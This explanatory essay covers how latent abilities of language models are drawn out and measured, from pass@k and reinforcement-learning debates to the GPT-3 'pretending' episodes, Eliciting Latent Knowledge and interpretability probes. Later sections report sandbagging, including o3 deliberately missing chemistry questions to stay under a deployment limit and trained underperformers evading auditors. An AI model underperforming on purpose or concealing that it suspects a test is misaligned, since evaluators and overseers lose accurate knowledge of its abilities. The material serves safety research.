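Compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated for the original GPT-3 on MultiArith. Its ordinary few-shot scores barely rise with size, so we can't reasonably extrapolate how large a model would need to be to reach 44.3 percent. The measure also can't show whether a method brought out an old ability or added a new one. Giving a model a calculator would improve its arithmetic as much as a great deal of further training, even though the calculator would be doing the arithmetic.

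### Counting attempts with pass@k

Since 2024, the largest gains after pretraining have come from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, the program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded text more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this adds reasoning ability or only makes a model do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally.

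They usually test this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

A model with a 2 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a pass@1 of 2 percent, a pass@10 of 18 percent and a pass@100 of 87 percent.

Suppose a test has ten problems. The base model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of four easy problems, a 2 percent chance on each of four hard ones, and no chance on the last two. Reinforcement learning raises the chance to 95 percent on the easy problems and to 40 percent on two of the hard ones, but lowers it to zero on the other two hard ones. The scores, in percent, are as follows.

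| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 47.3 | 59.9 |
| 100 | 74.7 | 60.0 |
| 1,000 | 80.0 | 60.0 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model can solve more of the problems if someone can pick out the right answer from a hundred attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossing of the curves in real models. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. Most of the models were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and had 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics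 benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at k = 128. During training, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues also found, by checking how probable the trained models' solutions were under the base model, that the base model could already have produced them. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as then practised, did not extend what the base model could solve. It also left some of the base model's ability unused. For all six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's score on a single attempt was still far below the base model's score with 256 attempts. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what a model could solve.

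The base models overtook the trained models even though they were at a disadvantage in one respect. The base models received the same prompts as the trained models, without worked examples, and often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text.

### Lucky guesses and longer training

A high pass@k can come from guessing. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1 of 0.1 percent and a pass@1024 of 64 percent. A correct final number among a thousand attempts is therefore very weak evidence of mathematical ability.

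Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rarest successes to check whether they were lucky guesses. On GSM8K, the model solved 25 questions with an accuracy above zero but below 5 percent, and for 24 of them at least one solution had sound reasoning. AIME 2024 had seven such questions. The researchers set aside one unclear case and found sound reasoning for five of the other six. So the base model wasn't merely guessing, though seven AIME questions are very few. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a program that passes every test is almost impossible to write by luck.

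Wen and colleagues took the objection further in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025). They counted a correct answer only if the reasoning behind it was also correct, as judged by another language model. On recent AIME problems, the trained model then outperformed its base model even when each was given many attempts per problem. Some of the base models' apparent breadth in mathematics therefore probably came from lucky guesses.

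Karan and Du avoided the problem of picking out the right answer. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), they left the base model's weights unchanged and changed how they sampled text from it. They raised the probability of each complete answer to a power, such as 4, and sampled in proportion to the result, which favours high-probability answers.

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of one token at a time. It favors a token that leads to one likely answer over a token that leads to many unlikely ones. Suppose a first token A has a probability of 0.6 and leads to six answers, each with an overall probability of 0.1, while B has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a single answer. Raising the token probabilities to the fourth power makes the program choose A 84 percent of the time. Raising the probabilities of whole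 answers to the fourth power makes it choose B 98 percent of the time, because 0.4^4 is far larger than six times 0.1^4.

A program can't list every possible answer, so Karan and Du's method starts with a draft, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point onwards, and tends to keep versions that are more probable under the model. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from about 50 percent to about 75 percent, while reinforcement learning reached about 79 percent. On programming problems, which the reinforcement learning had not covered, the sampling method did slightly better than the trained model. It gave one answer per problem and used nothing outside the model to choose it. This is the best evidence that these models already had much of the ability they showed after reinforcement learning. The sampling does take several times as much computation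 per answer.

The evidence on the other side comes mainly from longer training. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter programming model that had trained for 832 steps. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weak. On some of the mathematics tests, where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems the trained model could solve was the same or smaller, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The starting model had learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it was not a plain base model.

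Ordinary reinforcement learning would have trouble going beyond the base model because it would rarely see a success on problems the base model almost never solves. Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and training allows 16 attempts. The chance of seeing any success is 0.16 percent. The usual algorithms compare the attempts with each other, so if all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can get past this limit. Training begins with problems the model sometimes solves and moves to harder ones as it improves. Each stage builds on something the model can already do, but the last stage may be far beyond what the base model would have produced in a realistic number of attempts.

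Part of this disagreement is about how many attempts the base model is allowed. Yue and colleagues point out that random typing would eventually produce every proof given unlimited attempts, so "the base model could have written it" is meaningful only for a stated number of attempts, k. At a few hundred attempts, most of what short reinforcement learning achieved in models of this size was ability the base model already had. Longer training on varied or carefully ordered tasks seems to add some new ability. These experiments are weaker evidence about the leading models of 2026, which are much larger and train for much longer. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on the 2020 GPT-3 model.

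### Abilities hidden on purpose

In all these experiments, researchers had to infer what the model could do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues instead made models whose true ability they knew. They trained language models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the ability without the password.

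Fine-tuning on a few good solutions often fully recovered an ability that had been locked behind a password. That is far too few examples to teach a model programming or mathematics. Training on one locked task often unlocked others too, even when they had different passwords. Reinforcement learning also often worked, though less reliably, when the researchers had no good solutions and could only score the model's answers.

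These results support nostalgebraist's view that a failed attempt at fine-tuning is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than a failed prompt is. But fine-tuning had also created the lock, and a little more fine-tuning may undo such a lock more easily than it would bring out an ability that training had never connected to the task. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues built a lock that was harder to remove. Prompts could still recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could recover them on programming tasks.

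### Two scores for the same model

Test conditions still affect the scores of the strongest models. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores from September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where a model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

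*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent in the standard set-up and 100 percent with the adapter. In the standard set-up, the new version scored 7.6 points higher than the old one. Changing the set-up raised the old version's score by 37.2 points and the new version's by 29.7.

The model's weights were identical in both tests, so the higher score reflects an ability that the standard set-up obscured. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the set-up. The adapter contains no information about the games and only gives the model back its own earlier reasoning. A person who forgot everything except a page of notes after each move would play worse too, and nobody would credit their usual score to their memory alone.

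In a different experiment, a set-up called PRO-LONG let GPT-6 Astra write and run code in addition to using its own memory, and the model built maze solvers and other small programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It now publishes scores from the standard set-up, to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and from the adapter, to show what a model can do with the features its developer built for it.

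### How hard to try before calling an ability absent

A safety tester often wants to show that a model can't do something, such as help with a cyberattack. The score with the adapter is then the relevant one, since customers and attackers won't restrict themselves to a neutral set-up. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) likewise asks developers to use state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computation per answer. These methods should at least match what realistic misusers could manage and how people are expected to use the model. The code also asks developers to guard against sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance.

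METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommended in its 2024 elicitation guidelines that testers read a model's failures and separate the real ones from the spurious ones. A failure is spurious if modest effort could fix its cause, such as a missing tool, a refusal or a badly formatted answer. By this standard, GPT-3's score of zero on WiC when given no examples should not count as evidence about its grasp of word meanings.

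More than one person should also try to draw out an ability. While preparing their step-by-step prompts, Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them couldn't write a prompt that worked, despite their best attempts, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. On another task, tracking whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, prompts by different people scored between 71.4 and 99.6 percent. A single tester's failure to draw out a dangerous ability would therefore be weak evidence that a model is safe.

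Even a thorough test covers only the methods known at the time. A tester who gave GPT-3 eight ordinary examples in 2020 would have seen it solve 8 percent of the MultiArith problems. Two years later, a newer method raised that to 44 percent with the same weights. A company that offers a model only through its own service can retest it when a new method appears and restrict it if necessary. Once the weights are public, nobody can withdraw them, so the safety margin has to allow for methods not yet invented.

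## Models that know more than they say

A model may fail to write something it knows for three reasons. The prompt may not call for it, as when someone asks for a poem about a horse and the model leaves out how many teeth horses have. The model may be imitating someone who lacks the knowledge, such as a small child in a story. Or it may be sandbagging, which, unlike the other two, means withholding the knowledge for a purpose, such as avoiding restrictions its developers would impose if it scored well on a test.

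The remedy depends on the reason. If the prompt was unclear, a clearer request should help. If the model was imitating the child in the prompt, replacing the child with a vet should help. Neither change is certain to work if the model has a goal of its own, because it might still have that goal under the new prompt.

GPT-3 could provide evidence about prompting and imitation. It had learned to predict text by both ignorant and informed writers. It could also write a character, such as a spy, who keeps a secret, but the purpose would be the character's. In a 2020 discussion, one commenter suggested that if GPT-3 itself pretended to be stupid, it would be "predicting a less likely sequence, in service of some other goal". Training discourages this, because assigning a lower probability to likely text raises the loss.

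### John's lesson in parentheses

In July 2020, Arthur Breitman, a software entrepreneur, used AI Dungeon, a game based on GPT-3, to write a story about a student called John who was learning to tell whether parentheses balance. Parentheses balance if each opening one pairs with a later closing one and none is left over, so "( ) ( )" balances and "( ) (" does not. GPT-3 wrote John's answers, and John did badly however often his teacher corrected him.

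Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that this might be "the first case of an AI pretending to be stupider than it is". He argued that GPT-3 only predicts how a text continues, rather than doing its best to make John clever, and that someone who had read about John's mistakes might well predict more of them. GPT-3 may have been unable to recognise balanced parentheses, or able to do so only with another prompt. It may also have recognised them in this story and still written John getting them wrong. Yudkowsky found it scariest that nobody knew which explanation was true.

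Yudkowsky offered OpenAI $1,000 if it had a way to tell definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" failed in that run. OpenAI could not collect the money just by showing that GPT-3 also failed with many other prompts, which he considered a less interesting answer. He expected the bounty to go unclaimed, and he urged OpenAI to record the inputs and random seeds of such runs and to develop ways of seeing inside its models.

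A user called Bird Concept posted the offer on LessWrong on 21 July, partly hoping that others could make progress with clever prompts. Nobody appears to have claimed it. The AI Alignment Forum's *Bounties & Prizes (active)* still listed it in late 2025, but this is weak evidence, because a paid bounty would stay listed until someone removed it.

### Was GPT-3 pretending?

One commenter counted John's answers and found 18 of 32 correct. Random guessing would do at least that well 30 percent of the time, so the score doesn't show that John's answers depended on the parentheses at all. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's suggestion either, because a perfect imitation of a guessing student would also score about half.

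A much lower score would have been more informative. Another commenter proposed looking for a prompt that made GPT-3 get true-or-false questions wrong far more often than chance, since a model needs some information about the right answer to avoid it reliably. Random guessing would produce nine or fewer correct answers on 32 questions only 1 percent of the time.

Breitman had also edited the transcript. GPT-3 sometimes wrote the teacher's lines as well as John's, and he removed inaccurate feedback from them. Those errors count against the idea that GPT-3 was pretending, because a model that could apply the rule and was only imitating John's ignorance should have written the teacher's lines correctly. GPT-3 also did not consistently portray John as a slow learner. At one point it wrote that he had answered every question correctly by the end of the lesson.

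To pretend in this way, GPT-3 would also have had to keep track of what a character doesn't know. A commenter tested this with a scenario in which Bob is only pretending to read a book in French when a friend asks him to summarise it. About 20 to 30 percent of GPT-3's completions made some sense of Bob's position. GPT-3 did have this ability, but it was so unreliable that GPT-3 is unlikely to have kept up a pretence over 32 answers.

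Reports differed on whether GPT-3 could do the task. One person spent a long time in AI Dungeon having GPT-3 play mathematicians, calculators and a Python interpreter, which would have no reason to act stupid, but none of them worked reliably. Someone else gave it a plain list of inputs and outputs and got four right answers out of four, which guessing would produce one time in sixteen. Matt Brockman, who had access to OpenAI's API, found that GPT-3 could repair the parentheses in expressions like f(f(f(x))) but did very badly on parentheses alone. He suspected that it had trouble counting, as in Gwern's test of odd and even numbers. GPT-3 probably had a weak ability that worked on short or familiar strings.

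Several people thought the imitation itself was unremarkable. Breitman wrote that GPT-3 "didn't 'pretend' not to know", and that in a role-playing game it would naturally predict that a stoned friend or a young nephew doesn't know something. One commenter said that GPT-3 sometimes acting dumber than it could was "so blatantly the thing you'd expect to happen".

When GPT-3 writes a character such as a confused student, the network might work out the right answer and then choose a plausible mistake. It might also write what a confused student would say without ever working out the answer, in which case there is no hidden answer. The transcript can't distinguish these cases, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 was computing the right answers.

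One proposal was to put the same question to a clever character and a stupid one and compare the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the right answer. A large difference would show that the choice of character matters, but not whether the network had worked out the right answer while writing the stupid character, which was what Yudkowsky wanted to know.

### Hawking's cookies

In another forum thread that summer, about whether GPT-3 could reason, Daniel Kokotajlo set up a conversation in AI Dungeon with the physicist Stephen Hawking, whom his prompt described as very smart. He asked how many cookies there would be on three plates with one cookie each, and Hawking answered eight. GPT-3 then wrote Kokotajlo's next line for him, in which he objected that the answer was three, and Hawking agreed. Kokotajlo concluded that GPT-3 "knows more than it often lets on".

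GPT-3 could produce the right answer, but it may not have worked it out yet when it wrote "eight", so the error doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. AI Dungeon chose tokens partly at random, so it may have picked "eight" even though "three" was more probable. The correction also restated the whole problem before giving the answer, which may have helped in the way that step-by-step prompts do. And a correction is likely text to follow a wrong answer.

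A GPT-3 story about a character called Holo is equally ambiguous. Holo has to add 8, 2, 8, 1 and 1, and suggests 19. She then sees on a screen that the answer is 20 and says that she has lost again. GPT-3 may have worked out 20 and made Holo miss by one, or it may have guessed twice near the total and been right the second time. A commenter asked what tools would be needed to find out which happened.

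Other attempts at the cookie problem show how much the framing mattered. One user had to ask AI Dungeon 20 times how many cookies were on four plates of two before it answered 8, and even then its explanation was "There are 4 cookies". Another presented the problem as "Exercise 11", as in a textbook, and got eight without any other preparation. Textbooks nearly always print the right answer, while characters in adventure games often get things wrong.

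### Teaching GPT-3 to reject nonsense

Nonsense questions give the clearest evidence that prompts were limiting GPT-3. *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, by Kevin Lacker, used OpenAI's standard question-and-answer prompt, which contained five sensible questions with correct answers. Given nonsense questions after this prompt, GPT-3 answered that the sun has one eye and that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. Lacker wrote that GPT-3 didn't quite know how to call a question nonsense, and that other prompts could change its behaviour drastically.

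Nick Cammarata of OpenAI found a prompt that got GPT-3 to flag nonsense questions. The prompt described a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and it included two examples. Arram Sabeti tested a longer version in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. Five of its seven mistakes on sensible questions were about things it could not have known, such as the password to Larry Page's email.

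Every example question in Lacker's prompt deserved a straight answer, so GPT-3 was most likely to continue with one. Cammarata's instruction allowed it to reject a question instead, and it often did so when appropriate. Nothing suggests that GPT-3 had been withholding this ability.

The ability was cruder than the totals imply, because GPT-3 was partly matching the wording of the examples. It at first rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" because both examples that began with "How" were nonsense. Sabeti fixed this by adding two sensible "How" questions, and his total counts the hard drive question as correct. After an example about jumping from Hawaii to seventeen, GPT-3 also rejected "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?"

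Ernest Davis suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. Davis (2022) added a third option, "I don't know", and asked questions that were meaningful but odd. GPT-3 answered "Yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. On a very small sample, Davis judged that it told the three kinds of question apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". The better prompt therefore brought out a rough ability to detect odd questions, but not an understanding of what makes a question meaningless.

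### Demski and the spelling mistakes

In 2021, the safety researcher Abram Demski wrote on the same forum that GPT-3 was almost certainly "hiding its intelligence" in small ways. His example was that when GPT-3 continues a prompt containing spelling mistakes, it will "intentionally" make more of them, although it can spell the words correctly in other contexts.

Another user replied that this was simply what a predictor does: "It's not a spelling mistake, it's a spelling prediction." The user added that anyone who wanted correct spelling should train the model to produce it. Demski agreed that this would work for spelling, since a spellchecker could clean the training text, but he asked how anyone could do the same for every kind of deliberate mistake, including bad medical advice, for which no comparable tool exists.

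His correspondent suggested building systems with a goal, and pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, tries to win and doesn't make mistakes on purpose. Demski answered that AlphaGo hides information too. It presumably has many concepts about the state of a game that it never communicates to people, because doing so doesn't help it win. He didn't consider this sinister. The two largely agreed about what GPT-3 was doing, but disagreed about whether "deception" was a good word for it.

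Demski's spelling example is stronger than John's parentheses example in one respect, because nobody doubts that GPT-3 could spell. A continuation full of mistakes is good evidence of imitation, but it doesn't show that the network first retrieves the correct spelling and then suppresses it, as the word "hiding" suggests.

### From anecdotes to a research problem

Ajeya Cotra turned the general worry into a programme of experiments in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). In one of her examples, GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of medical text and might have been able to give better medical advice than many people, but it was trained to continue text, not to give the best advice it could. Cotra wanted researchers to find general methods for getting models to give the best advice they can.

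Ajeya Cotra proposed a test called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model could potentially do better than one group, such as laypeople, but not as well as another, such as doctors. The laypeople try to get the best possible advice out of the model without the doctors' help, and the doctors then judge the results. Because the doctors can check the answers, researchers don't have to decide what the model "really" knows. The test also lets researchers practice for a future in which models' knowledge exceeds everyone's and no experts can judge the results.

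Lin, Hilton and Evans measured one form of the problem in *TruthfulQA* (2021). They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. A model that imitates human text well may repeat the misconception that they get arthritis. Lin and colleagues called such answers imitative falsehoods.

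The best result came from the largest GPT-3 with a prompt about a Professor Smith, who was told to give literally true answers and to say "I have no comment" if unsure. It answered 58 percent of the questions truthfully, against 94 percent for a person. Many of those truthful answers were refusals to answer, and only 21 percent of its answers were both true and informative. In most of the model families tested, the larger models were less truthful. Larger models did better when a few words were changed to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, so the decline was specific to questions that involve misconceptions.

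The results fit the idea that a model can give worse answers as it gets better at imitating text, but they don't show that GPT-3 had learned the truth each time it repeated a myth. Where a myth is more common on the web than its correction, the model may have learned only the myth. Lin and colleagues also wrote more than half of the questions by testing drafts on GPT-3 and dropping most of those it got right, which lowered its score compared with an ordinary test.

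### The puzzle in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which people can't check the answer. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, learns to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and places a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The video looks fine, but the predictor's internal activity may represent that the diamond is gone, because this can matter for predicting what happens later.

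The obvious solution is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People supply the correct answers for cases they are sure about. The reporter could learn to do this in two ways:

- It could translate what the predictor represents about the diamond into words.
- It could work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that.

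Both reporters give the same answers in every training case, because people labelled only the cases in which their beliefs were right. The reporters therefore have the same loss, and training does not favour the honest translator. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when an honest answer is needed. Hiring labellers who are more careful would catch some tricks, but the reporter could then learn to predict what those labellers believe.

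The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, offered prizes for solutions in early 2022. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for the promising ones, but none solved the problem completely.

The problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* closely resembles John's lesson, since in both, a system that predicts a person's words may have better information than the words reveal. An important difference is that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* stipulates that the predictor knows where the diamond is, and the problem is how to get at that knowledge. Nobody had established that there was any such knowledge in John's case.

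### Reading knowledge from internal activity

As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. If these distinguish true statements from false ones, researchers might read the model's knowledge from them directly. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried this without any correct answers in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They gave a model each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and looked for a simple function of the activations that assigned each version a probability of being true. They chose the function that minimised

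```
(p_yes − (1 − p_no))^2 + min(p_yes, p_no)^2
```

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if one of them is near zero, which rules out answering 50 percent to everything. Across six models and ten datasets, the method was on average 4 points more accurate than the models' zero-shot answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to write wrong answers.

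But many things besides truth have this yes-or-no structure. In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, and the method often found Alice's opinion instead of the right answer. A network that predicts what characters say has to represent what they believe, so applying such a method to John's lesson might find only what John thinks.

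*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives hidden knowledge an exact definition. For one question, take every pair of a correct and an incorrect answer and score each answer by some method. Then

```
knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs
```

External knowledge measures how well the model's probabilities rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Internal knowledge measures the same thing using scores that a simple classifier computes from the model's activations. A model has hidden knowledge if its internal knowledge is higher than its external knowledge. Suppose a question has one correct answer and four incorrect ones. If the model's probabilities rank the correct answer above two of the incorrect ones, and the classifier ranks it above all four, external knowledge is 0.5 and internal knowledge is 1.

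In three open models, internal knowledge of facts was on average 40 percent higher, in relative terms, than external knowledge. In some cases the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts. The prompts asked for the facts plainly and involved no character. So these models could apparently recognise some answers they couldn't produce, much as people can recognise a name they can't recall. This doesn't fit any of the three reasons well, and it suggests that not every gap between knowledge and output is concealment.

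More recent methods can reveal things researchers had not thought to ask about. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, one of which describes an activation in words while the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstructions, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

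Anthropic used this on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Other methods supported the finding. This is closer to what Yudkowsky had asked for than anything available in 2020. But the method's training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret, so a fluent description may still mislead.

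A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers. It averages Jacobians, tables of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly, over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported that some positions add mostly noise. Their version groups similar activations, learns which groups to discard, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. They presented this as an early result.

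*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explained why Anthropic has shifted its research towards such tools. Fully explaining how a network works has proved difficult, while turning its internal activity into text is proving practical. The need has also grown, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, but Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

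### Sandbagging in recent models

Researchers have direct evidence that some models will underperform on purpose. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3, before answering a set of chemistry questions, found a document stating that a model scoring above 50 percent would not be deployed. In its written reasoning, o3 decided to get some questions wrong to stay below the limit. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage this behaviour, so the case shows that it is possible but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

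Sandbagging is hard to detect without such an admission. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of them trained to underperform under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Tests based only on the models' answers failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models' full performance, much as fine-tuning had unlocked the password-locked models of 2024. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so improvement did not prove sandbagging.

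None of this shows that GPT-3 was sandbagging in 2020. o3 had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded results, while GPT-3 had been trained only to predict text. o3 had also read that a high score would have consequences, and it could plan in writing before it answered. GPT-3 had to give John's answers immediately, in a story that gave it no incentive to make him fail.

The two cases also differ in their evidence. o3 wrote down a plan to fail, while the evidence for John is only a near-chance score from an edited transcript, with no record of the same model reliably solving the same problems under another prompt. Later sandbagging makes it more plausible that some model will do what Yudkowsky described, but it hardly changes the odds that a base model had already done it.

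Today's tools might settle part of the original question. A network's activations depend only on its weights and the text it has processed, so a researcher with AI Dungeon's version of GPT-3 and Breitman's unedited transcript could reproduce the activations without the random seed. The researcher could train a classifier on the activations for other strings of parentheses, then test whether it finds the right answer in the activations just before John gave a wrong one. If it did, GPT-3's activations would have contained the right answer even though John gave a wrong one. Showing that GPT-3 had withheld the answer for a purpose of its own would take further evidence.

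## Overhangs in hardware, spending and ability

If a trained model can do more than people get it to do, a better method could bring out the unused ability all at once. Safety writers call an unused stock like this an overhang. They first used the word for computers, then for money, and more recently for the abilities of trained models.

| Overhang | What is unused | What would release it |
|---|---|---|
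| Hardware | Computers that exist but do not run AI | Software for powerful AI |
| Spending | Money that could buy much larger training runs | A belief that larger models are worth the price |
| Ability | Things a trained model could do | Better prompts, tools or light training, or more skilled users |

Hardware, spending and ability overhangs can each exist without the others. If cheap computers are plentiful but nobody knows how to program an AI, there is only a hardware overhang. There is only an ability overhang when a company has spent all its money on one model and its customers prompt it badly.

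### Computers waiting for software

The hardware sense of "overhang" is at least ten years older than GPT-3. Some forecasters had argued that once computers as powerful as the brain became cheap, human-level AI would follow within a few decades. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined what would happen if software turned out to be the harder part. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

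If hardware limits AI, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford. They will have little left over for more copies, and further progress can go only as fast as new hardware arrives. If software limits AI, computers keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing idea. If that idea comes 20 years after the hardware was good enough, and computing power per dollar has doubled every two years, the money that would once have run one copy will run 1,024.

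Sandberg concluded that a late breakthrough would be more sudden and more dangerous than an early one. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the systems safe, and whoever got there first would have strong reasons to cut corners.

*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) made the same argument under the name "computing overhang". It said that AIs copied across existing computers might soon outnumber people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. *Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the forecasting group AI Impacts, also describes the alternative. If the software comes before the hardware is cheap, the first powerful AI will be very expensive and therefore rare.

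### Jones's case for a spending overhang

In July 2020, the LessWrong user orthonormal remarked that a short path from GPT-3 to transformative AI would at least make a hardware overhang less likely. Jones replied that the world might already be in another kind of overhang. He defined an overhang as a period when people have long been able to build transformative AI but haven't, because nobody has realised it is possible. When someone does build it, it is far more capable than anyone expected. A later LessWrong thread, *Taboo "compute overhang"* (2023), proposed calling this a "pre-AGI" (artificial general intelligence) overhang, to distinguish it from spare computers that a finished AGI could use.

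Jones argued from GPT-3's commercial value, which he thought obvious and immediate, rather than from the few-shot gap. He compared the model's cost with what large companies spend. Training had cost an estimated $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so $1 billion for a model 100 times larger was affordable. Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product much further from market. Jones wrote that the only thing missing was for executives to think of language models as a business.

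Jones also thought that computation could be much cheaper. The $5 million estimate is based on Nvidia's V100 chips at $10,000 each, or about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day. A $1,000 gaming card could in theory provide a petaflop/s-day for $25. A run with 100 times GPT-3's 3,600 petaflop/s-days would cost $360 million at the first price and $9 million at the second. Jones treated the $25 price as a lower bound that nobody would reach in practice, since GPT-3 would otherwise have appeared much sooner.

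He then went through the things other than money that might stop such a project.

| Possible limit | Jones's estimate | His judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling laws | May break down near 10,000 petaflop/s-days | Perhaps only because the tests used 1,024-token passages |
| Context window | Cost grows with the square of its length | Many possible fixes, but perhaps not within months |
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens for 1,000 times the computation | Unlikely to be a limit, as books alone hold more words |
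| Networking | 500,000 chips instead of 500 | Possibly serious, and slow to solve |
| Chip supply | GPT-3 took about 1 percent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales | Several such projects could use up the supply |
| Competition | Rival models push profits towards zero | Doubtful while there is so much human work to replace |
| Running costs | $2 a page at 1,000 times the scale | Still cheap |

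He considered none of these limits fatal, and he expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies, "with timelines measured in months". That timing is doubtful because he himself conceded that three of the seven limits (the context window, networking and chip supply) might take longer than months to overcome.

The scaling laws posed a more basic problem, because a run 100 times the size of GPT-3's would be far past the point where their formulas start to conflict. Gwern replied in the comments that this point was very vague, somewhere between 10,000 and a million petaflop/s-days, and that GPT-3 was still on the curve.

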